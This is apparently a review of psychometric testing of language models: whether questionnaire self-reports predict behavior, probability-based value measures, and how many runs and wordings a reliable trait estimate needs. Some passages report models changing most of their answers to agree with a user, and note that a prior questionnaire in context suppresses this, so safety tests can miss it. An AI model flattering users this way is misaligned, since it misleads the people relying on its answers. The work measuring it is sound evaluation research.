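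| Task | Big Five, shared | Big Five, separate | Planned behavior, shared | Planned behavior, separate | Repeatability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Implicit bias | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Of the 88 Big Five correlations for individual models in shared conversations, three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Chance would produce about four significant correlations. With personas, the average correlations for the selected traits ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. The highest, between openness and risk-taking in a shared conversation, may be due to chance because it is the largest of eight, but correlations between broad traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed about 0.20 in people either.

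The planned-behavior questionnaire predicted behavior much better in shared conversations, with an average correlation of 0.40 over the first three tasks, compared with about 0.47 between intention and behavior in people. Its test was also easier, because its items named a strategy and the researchers scored behavior by how well it matched that strategy, whereas the Big Five items named no task. The researchers acknowledge this difference and say they wanted to test specificity.

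Questionnaire answers predicted behavior much better when the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, and the sycophancy results show that this was because answering the questionnaire changed the behavior. Models changed 55% of their answers to agree with the user when the conversation contained no questionnaire, 43% after they rated a strategy of deferring when uncertain, and almost none after they rated a strategy of independent judgment.

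The Big Five Inventory had a similar effect, even though it mentions none of the tasks. When it came first, the models changed 17% of their answers in the sycophancy task instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards per round instead of 8.9. The researchers conclude that any self-report in the context can shift later behavior. A comparison with an unrelated exchange of the same length would show whether the personality items caused the shift or any earlier text would have.

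Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept clearly positive planned-behavior correlations in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66 across the tasks. Personas made the questionnaire answers more repeatable but did not produce such a correlation in any of the other nine models.

Some of the correlations that remained in separate conversations may come from the scoring. The task there mentioned no strategy, so the researchers apparently scored the same behavior against both strategies. If a model always sorts words in a stereotyped way, its behavior matches the "fast intuitive" strategy well and the "unbiased" strategy badly. If it also states a stronger intention to be unbiased than to be fast and intuitive, the correlation is negative even though its behavior never changes.

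This probably explains much of the −0.66 for implicit bias. When the researchers instead compared changes in intention with changes in the raw bias score, in shared conversations, the link shrank to 0.16 in magnitude. The larger figure still shows that the models' stated preferences went against their usual behavior, but not that a model becomes more biased in the runs where it states a stronger intention to avoid bias.

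### What a stateless questionnaire can predict

When a user sends a model a request, the context normally doesn't include a questionnaire that a researcher gave the model earlier. If a study runs the questionnaire and the behavioral task in separate stateless calls, only the weights, system prompt and settings that the calls share can link the answers to the behavior. In a shared conversation, the model's answers are also in the context, and it can continue in line with them. A match between self-report and behavior may then come from the presence of those answers, in which case it would disappear in normal use.

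A tester could separate these explanations by writing the opposite answers into the conversation before the task. If the behavior follows the inserted answers, the match comes from the text in the conversation. The sycophancy results also show that a safety tester who asked about independent judgment first would find almost no sycophancy in models that are sycophantic more than half the time without the questionnaire. The researchers recommend separate sessions for any test meant to predict behavior in deployment.

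A shared conversation is the better test when the product puts a self-description in the context. If a company's system prompt describes its assistant as cautious, the company needs to measure how that text affects risk-taking. That effect would be a property of the model and the prompt together.

### Questionnaires and the probabilities of replies

Researchers can also study a model's tendencies without asking it to describe itself. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire profiles with the probabilities that eight open models assigned to replies expressing different values. The questionnaires were the 40- and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) and the 44- and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory (BFI). The models answered them at temperature 0, so repeating the questionnaires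 would have produced nearly the same profiles.

The replies came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries, each with five prewritten replies. To build it, researchers asked 681 people to rate how close the replies were to their own thinking and to complete questionnaires on values and personality. A reply counts as expressing a value or trait if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores on that value or trait.

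The log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, its probability is 0.08 and its log probability is about −2.53. The score for a value c is then:

score(c) = average over queries of [average log P(reply | query) for the replies that express c]

Ranking a model's values and personality traits by these probability scores gave a different order from the questionnaires. The two versions of the values questionnaire (PVQ) had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with each other, and the two versions of the personality questionnaire (BFI) had one of 0.77. The probability rankings correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for personality traits.

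Song and colleagues also measured whether items for the same value or trait received similar scores, using eta-squared:

η² = variation between the averages of the groups / total variation between items

If a model gave every benevolence item a 6 and every power item a 2, the labels would explain all the variation between those items, and η² would be 1. The average η² was 0.526 for the PVQ-40 and 0.492 for the BFI-44, so the labels explained about half of the variance. With K groups and N items, random labels would explain (K − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance on average, which is 9/39, or 0.231, for the PVQ-40 and 4/43, or 0.093, for the BFI-44. After subtracting this chance level and rescaling, the labels explain about 38% for the PVQ-40 and 44% for the BFI-44.

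The reply probabilities had no such structure. For values, η² ranged from 0.020 to 0.070 across the eight models, around the chance level of 0.040. The result for personality traits was also no better than chance.

However, the gap between 0.526 and these figures exaggerates the difference between the methods. When Song and colleagues scored the same replies by people's ratings, η² for values was only 0.084, compared with a chance level of 0.023. Even people's preferences, which had a detectable structure, explained little of the variation among replies this diverse.

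Length also affects the measure, because a 100-token reply usually has a much lower log probability than a 50-token one, whatever values it expresses. The gap in the rankings remained significant after the researchers corrected for this. The results are good evidence that the neat structure of the questionnaires doesn't appear in this measure, but weaker evidence that the models have no consistent preferences in what they write. The measure also covers only prewritten replies, which may differ from what a model would write.

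The neat structure may arise because the models recognize what each item measures. Song and colleagues asked seven of the models whether an item measured a given value or trait. Their average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches and is 1 for perfect answers, was 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the Value Portrait replies. The researchers then reworded the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a statement about keeping a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. On the BFI-44, η² fell from 0.492 to 0.241, with a drop in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 0.526 to 0.432, but this drop was not statistically significant.

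The drop on the BFI-44 supports the recognition account, but the new items are also more specific, and a talkative person might not do the particular thing an item describes. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop comes from the change in content. A comparison of four pairs of models also supports the account. The instruction-tuned versions had a higher η² than their base models on the original PVQ-40 (0.613 compared with 0.417) but not on the reworded one (0.447 compared with 0.453). Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the models' response to recognizable items in particular.

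### A response tendency instead of a trait

Shao and colleagues avoid much of this criticism because they ask only whether questionnaires produce reproducible, model-specific response profiles, and they reject the inference to human-like personality. Answering a questionnaire is itself behavior, so a stable difference between two models' answers is a real, though narrow, difference in behavior. In their study, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 37.81% of the items, compared with 1.94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A developer choosing between those models for survey work could use these figures without any theory of personality.

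A repeatable signature doesn't require a questionnaire. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified the model behind a set of forty one-word answers 92.5% of the time. It also identified 14 models 98% of the time on a later day, using 31 questions asked twice, and got ten out of ten right on a second host. This supports the weaker claim, but it also shows that one-word answers are a simpler way to tell models apart or notice a change than a psychological questionnaire. A questionnaire is worth the extra trouble only if its items help predict how the model will respond to related requests, and that has to be tested.

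The weaker claim also needs more than agreement between repeats. Shao and colleagues say that researchers must check whether a profile is stable over repeated runs and alternative prompts before comparing models. Meyer and colleagues set a higher standard for traits, which should reappear across different items, framings and tasks, because a habit of choosing certain options can also be systematic. Such a habit is a legitimate finding under the weaker claim if researchers report it as a habit of choosing high numbers and not as agreeableness. Comparisons of versions also need dated, pinned models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated the same stateless test on three dates and found a change behind a single model identifier.

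Anyone who uses questionnaire scores to choose a model needs evidence that models with different scores also behave differently. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* suggests that self-reports can help with this choice, but its evidence is mixed. Of eight links between a model's average Big Five score and its average behavior, four were in the expected direction and four in the opposite one. Only two of the eight were significant. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as expected, but models with higher openness scores showed more implicit bias, when less was expected. The study covered 11 models, which are too few to settle the matter.

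Better questionnaire items alone may not close the gap between what models report and what they do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used scales written for language models, and only self-reported verbosity clearly matched behavior. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at 0.18 with human ratings of the same replies. If the human-rating correlation covers all 25 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.54, so the true correlation could be absent or fairly strong. A study with only language models as judges would have reported a moderate link.

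## How many runs are enough

Researchers have published trait profiles based on as few as 5 runs and as many as 250. The number needed depends on the claim. Thirty-five runs can be plenty to estimate an average score but far too few to show that a model's answers never change. The usual formulas also assume that runs are independent, so each run needs a fresh context and, if the software uses a seed, a new seed.

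### Estimating one model's score

To estimate a model's average score to within h points with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about this many runs:

n = (1.96 × σ / h)²

Estimating a mean score to within ±h with 95% confidence takes about n = (1.96σ/h)² runs, where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. If σ is 0.3 and h is 0.1, n is 5.88², or about 35. Halving h to 0.05 takes four times as many runs, about 139.

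Researchers usually have to estimate σ from the same runs, which adds uncertainty when there are few runs. The interval is then the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the estimated standard deviation and t replaces 1.96. For five runs t is 2.78, so a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a margin of 2.78 × 0.3/√5, or about 0.37. A five-run average of 3.75 would be compatible with a long-run average from 3.38 to 4.12.

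The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it varies widely between models and traits. In the 100-run study of four models, the standard deviation on the 1-to-5 scale was 0.29 for Llama3.1-8B's neuroticism and 0.10 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness. A precision of 0.1 takes about 35 runs for Llama's neuroticism and 7 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness.

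A small pilot gives only a rough idea of σ. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the true value could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.55, and the number of runs needed could be from about 16 to 115. Sending each item in its own stateless request narrows these ranges, because the variance of a trait score is then the sum of its k item variances divided by k², and each item provides its own estimate of spread. With twelve items that vary by similar amounts, the same ten runs put σ between roughly 0.26 and 0.35, and the number of runs needed between roughly 27 and 46.

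### Telling two models apart

To detect a true difference d between two models' average scores, the number of runs per model is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / d²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its *power*). If both models have a standard deviation of 0.3 and their averages differ by 0.2, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.18/0.04, or about 36 runs per model.

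Two models can be easy to tell apart on one trait and very hard to tell apart on another. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o and DeepSeek, treating their averages and variances from the 100-run study as the true values. Scores range from 12 to 60.

| Trait | Difference | Sum of the two variances | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 6.1 | 11.0 | 4 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.3 | 4.2 | 20 |
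| Openness | 1.3 | 7.4 | 35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.8 | 3.9 | 48 |
| Neuroticism | 0.0 | 5.5 | No number is enough |

(For extraversion the formula gives three, but it is slightly too optimistic for such small samples.)

Comparing many models takes more runs. Nine models form 36 pairs, so tests at the 5% level would produce one or two false differences on average even if all nine were the same. Dividing the 5% by 36 prevents most of these errors, but it raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.20 and roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

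### Claiming that runs are identical

Suppose each run has a probability p of differing from the model's usual profile. All n runs then match it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n identical runs:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If five runs give identical results, the chance that the next run will differ could still be as high as 45%. This upper limit falls to 26% after ten identical runs, 5% after 60 and 1% after 299. The true chance may be much lower, but if it were 45%, five runs would still agree about one time in 20.

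Counting answers instead of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Five identical runs of a 44-item questionnaire contain 220 unchanged answers. If all the items are equally steady, the upper limit on the chance that a given answer will change in the next run is only 1.4%. But that run has 44 answers, so the limit on the chance that at least one will change is still 45%.

### Reliability of an average

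For comparisons among several models, researchers often want an average with a certain reliability. The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the reliability of an average of n runs from the reliability r of a single run:

Rₙ = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Solving for n gives the number of runs needed to reach a target R:

n = [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − r) / r]

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.53 for single questionnaire items that models answered twice at temperature 1.0. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging four answers to an item would raise this to 0.82, and averaging eight to 0.90. When the researchers repeated items about eight months later, the correlation was 0.56, so the delay added no detectable error. Only 41 of the 50 models were still available to retest.

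Reliabilities can match the Spearman-Brown formula simply because of how they are calculated. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each scored 996 short answers three times. GPT's reliability was 0.935 for one run and 0.977 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. But the standard calculation derives both figures from the same variances, so they have to fit the formula. Testing the formula would require predicting the reliability of runs left out of the calculation. GPT's repeated scores matched exactly only 36% of the time, so a reliability above 0.9 doesn't mean that the model gives the same score each time.

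Some pairs of models can be hard to tell apart even when a score is highly reliable across the whole group. For the four models in the 100-run study, a single run's agreeableness score had a reliability of about 0.95, yet telling GPT-4o from DeepSeek on that trait would take 48 runs of each model. Most of the variance came from the gap between the two small models and the two large ones, which is obvious after one run.

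### When to add wordings instead of runs

All of these calculations deal only with run-to-run variance. The *generalizability coefficient* also includes the variance between wordings:

G = σ²_model / [σ²_model + σ²_wording/w + σ²_run/(w × n)]

Here w is the number of wordings and n is the number of runs of each. For comparisons between models, σ²_wording includes only wording effects that differ from model to model, since a wording that raises every model's score equally leaves the differences unchanged. For a single model's score, σ²_wording includes all of the variance due to wording.

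Increasing n shrinks only the last term, while increasing w shrinks both error terms. The table uses invented variances of 0.09 between models, 0.04 between wordings and 0.09 between runs.

| Wordings × runs of each | Total runs | Standard error of the score | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 1 × 20 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 5 × 1 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
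| 5 × 4 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 20 × 1 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Five wordings used once each give a better estimate of the average over wordings than one wording used 100 times. With a single wording, the standard error cannot fall below 0.20, the standard deviation between wordings. A researcher who ran one wording 100 times would report an interval of about ±0.06, but the uncertainty about the average over wordings would be about ±0.40.

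New wordings take work, because someone has to check that each one keeps the meaning of the original. If a new wording costs as much as several runs, it makes sense to use each wording more than once. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the equivalent choice between new test problems and repeated runs. In terms of wordings, the best number of runs for each is:

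n = √[(σ²_run / σ²_wording) × (cost of a wording / cost of a run)]

With the variances in the table and a wording that uses as much of the budget as ten runs, this gives 1.5 × 3.16, or about five runs per wording.

### The Dice Roll audit

The number of runs a study needs depends on what it compares. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), an audit of brand recommendations, reanalyzed studies that had sent the same questions to language models several times and counted the brands in each answer. The table compares two of the datasets, with variances on a logarithmic scale and 95% intervals in brackets.

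| | 250 different questions to three models | Five versions of one gift question to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Scored answers | 3,614 | 50 |
| Variance between the averages being compared | 0.414 | 0.006 |
| Variance between repeated answers | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| G at five runs | 0.96 (0.96 to 0.97) | 0.27 (0.00 to 0.52) |
| Runs needed for G = 0.80 | 1 | 56 (19 to no finite limit) |

The noise was almost the same in both datasets. The difference in G came from the averages, which varied about 70 times as much among the 250 questions as among the five versions of the gift question. Questions about different kinds of products produce very different numbers of brands, so one or two answers to each are enough to tell most of them apart. The versions of the gift question, such as those about a husband and a wife, produced similar numbers of brands.

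For a target of 0.80, the number of runs is 4 × (variance between repeats)/(variance between averages). For 0.90, the multiplier is 9, and the estimate for the gift question rises from 56 runs to 125. The upper bound is infinite because five versions are too few to show that the averages differ, and if they are equal, no number of runs can put them in order. When Żatuchin resampled the versions, the estimated variance between their averages was zero in 35% of the samples.

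A G of 0.27 is a problem for someone who wants to know which version produces more brands, but not for someone who wants Gemini's average over such gift questions, because it means that the choice of version matters little. One version's average typically differs from the overall average by about 8%, while a single answer varies by about 30%. More runs of one version therefore help a good deal at first, but after about 14 runs the choice of version becomes the larger source of error.

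High reliability doesn't guarantee a good chance of detecting a particular difference. Żatuchin simulated comparisons between two conditions with five runs each. A difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large, was significant in only 15% to 19% of the simulations under a rank-based test. Raising that to 80% took 15 to 25 runs per condition, consistent with the 20 given by the formula for two models. With three runs per condition, the test can't produce a significant result at the 5% level, whatever the data.

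The audit warrants some caution. An earlier version recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as 10 to 12 for a confirmatory study. The corrected version withdraws those recommendations because the reliability figures behind them came from a program that generated artificial data. Żatuchin also heads a company that sells the method, and collected all five of the original datasets.

The general method has better support. In a preregistered test on data from three other research groups, Żatuchin estimated the variances from up to ten runs and used them to predict the reliability of averages over various numbers of runs. Of the 39 predictions, 37 were within 0.05 of the observed value. In one dataset, ChatGPT had answered a political questionnaire as five personas over 100 rounds. Estimates from the first ten rounds predicted the reliability of 20- and 50-round averages to within 0.038.

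In a second dataset, which is even closer to trait research, 24 models each took a set of political tests ten times. Żatuchin estimates that five runs gave a G of at least 0.80 for 22 of the models but only about 0.07 for qwen-14b-chat, so a fixed rule of five runs would not have suited every model. Like the item-level ICC that Shao and colleagues used, these coefficients compare different tests or questions within a model, so they don't show how many runs are needed to tell one model from another.

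### The limit on what repetition can improve

Zhou and colleagues measured the same kind of limit on a programming benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 problems, with five runs per problem at a temperature of 0.3, and scored each program as passing or failing. If N is the number of problems and R is the number of runs, the variance of a model's pass rate is:

(variance between problems + variance between runs / R) / N

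Even unlimited runs would not remove the variance that comes from differences between problems. Repetition can therefore narrow the confidence interval by at most 1 − √ICC, where the ICC is the share of the variance in single results that comes from those differences. The ICCs of the 14 models with consistent settings ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, so unlimited repetition could narrow their intervals by between 2% and 23%, and by 14% for the median model. There was little variation between runs to average out because models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

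For trait scores, the items take the place of the problems. If a claim is only about a model's score on the BFI-2, the items are fixed and more runs always make the estimate more precise. If the claim is about extraversion in general, the researcher could have used other extraversion items, and the choice of items adds uncertainty that more runs can't remove. Suppose twelve items have long-run averages with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the answers to each item vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the general claim, the standard error of the trait score is then 0.27 with one run and 0.24 with five, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.23.

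How researchers should calculate an interval also depends on whether it is meant to apply to new problems or only to the ones tested. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 results for a model as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems tested. Treating five runs of twelve items as 60 independent answers is the same mistake. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids it by reporting an interval from resampling the items and, separately, the standard deviation over four runs.

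The 14% and 23% figures themselves don't carry over to questionnaires. A higher temperature would increase the variance between runs, as would items on which a model splits its answers, so averaging over repeated runs would remove more variance.

### Curves that seem to level off

Another common way to choose the number of runs is to plot the error against it and stop where the curve looks flat. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score a photograph of a lecture board 5,000 times. They chose 50 runs per image because the curve changed little beyond that point.

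The model gave the board 9 out of 10 for readability in 4,324 runs and 8 in the other 676, a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard error is therefore 0.15 with five runs, 0.05 with 50 and 0.02 with 200. It falls in proportion to 1/√n and never levels off, so where the curve looks flat depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Fifty runs gave an interval of about ±0.1, so 50 is a good choice for a study that needs that precision.

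Hirschenberger and colleagues probably needed far fewer than 50 runs per image for their main analysis, which averaged the scores of about 47 images per course. If the other images' scores varied as much between runs as this one's, a single run of each image would have given the course average a standard error of 0.05, compared with 0.007 for 50 runs. More runs also couldn't bring the model's readability scores closer to people's judgments. The model's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.287, while individual raters correlated with the average of the others at 0.446.

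Żatuchin's results show another problem with looking for a plateau, which is that it can appear later simply because the series is longer. In a dataset with ten runs per question, seven runs gave 80% of the available improvement in precision. In the 100-round political dataset, reaching 80% took 16 rounds, with 50 rounds as the reference point.

A convergence check can still reveal a bias from using fewer runs. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked models to list properties of abstract words and correlated the results with human answers. For one small model, Gemma-3-4B, the correlation was 0.322 using all 100 runs, but averaged 0.309 using random sets of ten.

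Using too few runs systematically lowers a correlation, because noise in the model's scores weakens their relationship with anything else. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √Rₙ, the square root of the reliability of the averaged scores. The correlations of 0.309 and 0.322 imply that a single run has a reliability of about 0.5 and a correlation with people of about 0.23. An average trait score doesn't have this bias, so with five runs it is as likely to be too high as too low, as long as the runs are a fair sample.

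Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the bias is about the same for every model and so doesn't affect how the models rank. But they tested this on only one model, and the formula implies that the bias lowers a model's score more when its answers are noisier. The top two models scored 0.375 and 0.373, so even a small difference in the bias could have changed their order.

### The run counts in trait studies

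The table shows how much precision the run counts in four trait studies allow. The third column assumes a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3, and the fourth gives the standard error of that standard deviation as a percentage of its value.

| Study | Runs | 95% interval for the average | Uncertainty in the standard deviation | Limit on the chance of a different run, if all match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
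| Nine models, by Shao and colleagues | 5 | ±0.37 | 35% | 45% |
| 25 models, with a questionnaire written for them | 30 | ±0.11 | 13% | 10% |
| Four models, by Wang and colleagues | 100 | ±0.06 | 7% | 3% |
| PERSIST | 250 | ±0.04 | 4% | 1% |

Shao and colleagues identified models quite well with five runs, but five runs are much weaker evidence for a small difference between two models on one trait, and they provide little information about rare answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used half of its 30 runs to choose items, then recalculated the scales' internal consistency on the other half and got essentially the same values. This is a good use of extra runs because items that look consistent by luck in one set should look worse in another.

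Wang and colleagues' 100 runs were more than enough to estimate the average scores. They were more useful for measuring how widely the scores vary, which was the study's aim, because a standard deviation takes many more runs to estimate well than an average does.

In PERSIST, each of the 250 runs used a new item order, so the extra runs reduced the uncertainty due to order. Running 125 orders twice each would have required the same number of runs and also separated the effect of order from other variation. The uncertainty in the standard deviation would have risen only slightly, from about 4% to 6%.

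Researchers often choose the number of runs to fit their budget. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* used five runs in its main analysis and three in an experiment with many more configurations. For an ordinary questionnaire, cost is rarely a good reason to stop at five. At Żatuchin's average price of half a cent per request, 35 runs of 44 separate items cost $7.70 per model, and requests for one-digit answers should cost less.

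### A procedure for choosing the number of runs

1. **Write down the claim and the precision it needs.** A researcher might want a model's average extraversion over reasonable wordings to within 0.2 points, or an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between two models. The choice should come before the results, since it is easy to decide afterwards that the precision was good enough.

2. **Run a pilot that repeats several wordings.** Five wordings with four runs each is a reasonable start. Żatuchin recommends about ten runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three, but in their tests two runs gave only a crude estimate of how much repetition could help. The pilot should include all the items, because some may be much less steady than others. In Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), *Don't Measure Once*, a study of brands and sources in AI search, some questions got nearly the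 same answer every time while others got almost entirely different ones.

3. **Calculate the variance components.** The run-to-run variance is the average of the variances within each wording. The wording variance is:

   σ²_wording = variance of the wording averages − σ²_run / n

The averages for different wordings would differ by chance even if wording had no effect, so the variance expected from chance has to be subtracted. Suppose the variance within wordings is 0.09, each wording is run four times, and the wording averages have a variance of 0.0625. The variance expected from chance is 0.09 / 4, or 0.0225, which leaves 0.04 as the wording variance. A negative result is usually set to zero, but five wordings are too few to establish that wording doesn't matter.

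4. **Choose the numbers of wordings and runs.** With these variances, one wording can't give a precision of 0.2 however often the researcher repeats it, because the wording variance alone gives an interval of ±0.39. Eleven wordings with two runs each are enough, allowing for the small number of wordings, and the second run makes it possible to check the run-to-run variance again. For a comparison between models, the researcher should use the same wordings for each.

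5. **Spread the runs over several days and alternate the wordings and models.** Changes in the service can otherwise look like differences between them. Apparent changes between dates also need a comparison with ordinary repeats. Schulte and colleagues found that the sources in AI search answers overlapped by 34% to 42% from one day to the next, but repeats within 24 hours overlapped by only 32% to 43%. Most of what looked like daily change was therefore ordinary variation.

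6. **Stop at the planned number, or when the interval is narrow enough.** To allow for the uncertainty in a pilot's standard deviation, a researcher can use the pilot's t value instead of 1.96 in the formula for one score. For a pilot of ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, this raises the number for a precision of 0.1 from 35 to 47. If the researcher instead checks the interval as the runs come in, a minimum of about 20 runs prevents an early stop after a few runs that happen to agree.

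The researcher should not stop as soon as a difference becomes significant. A researcher who checked for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches would wrongly find a difference between two identical models about 14% of the time. If the money runs out before the interval is narrow enough, the researcher can still publish the result with the wider interval and the number of runs needed to reach the target width.
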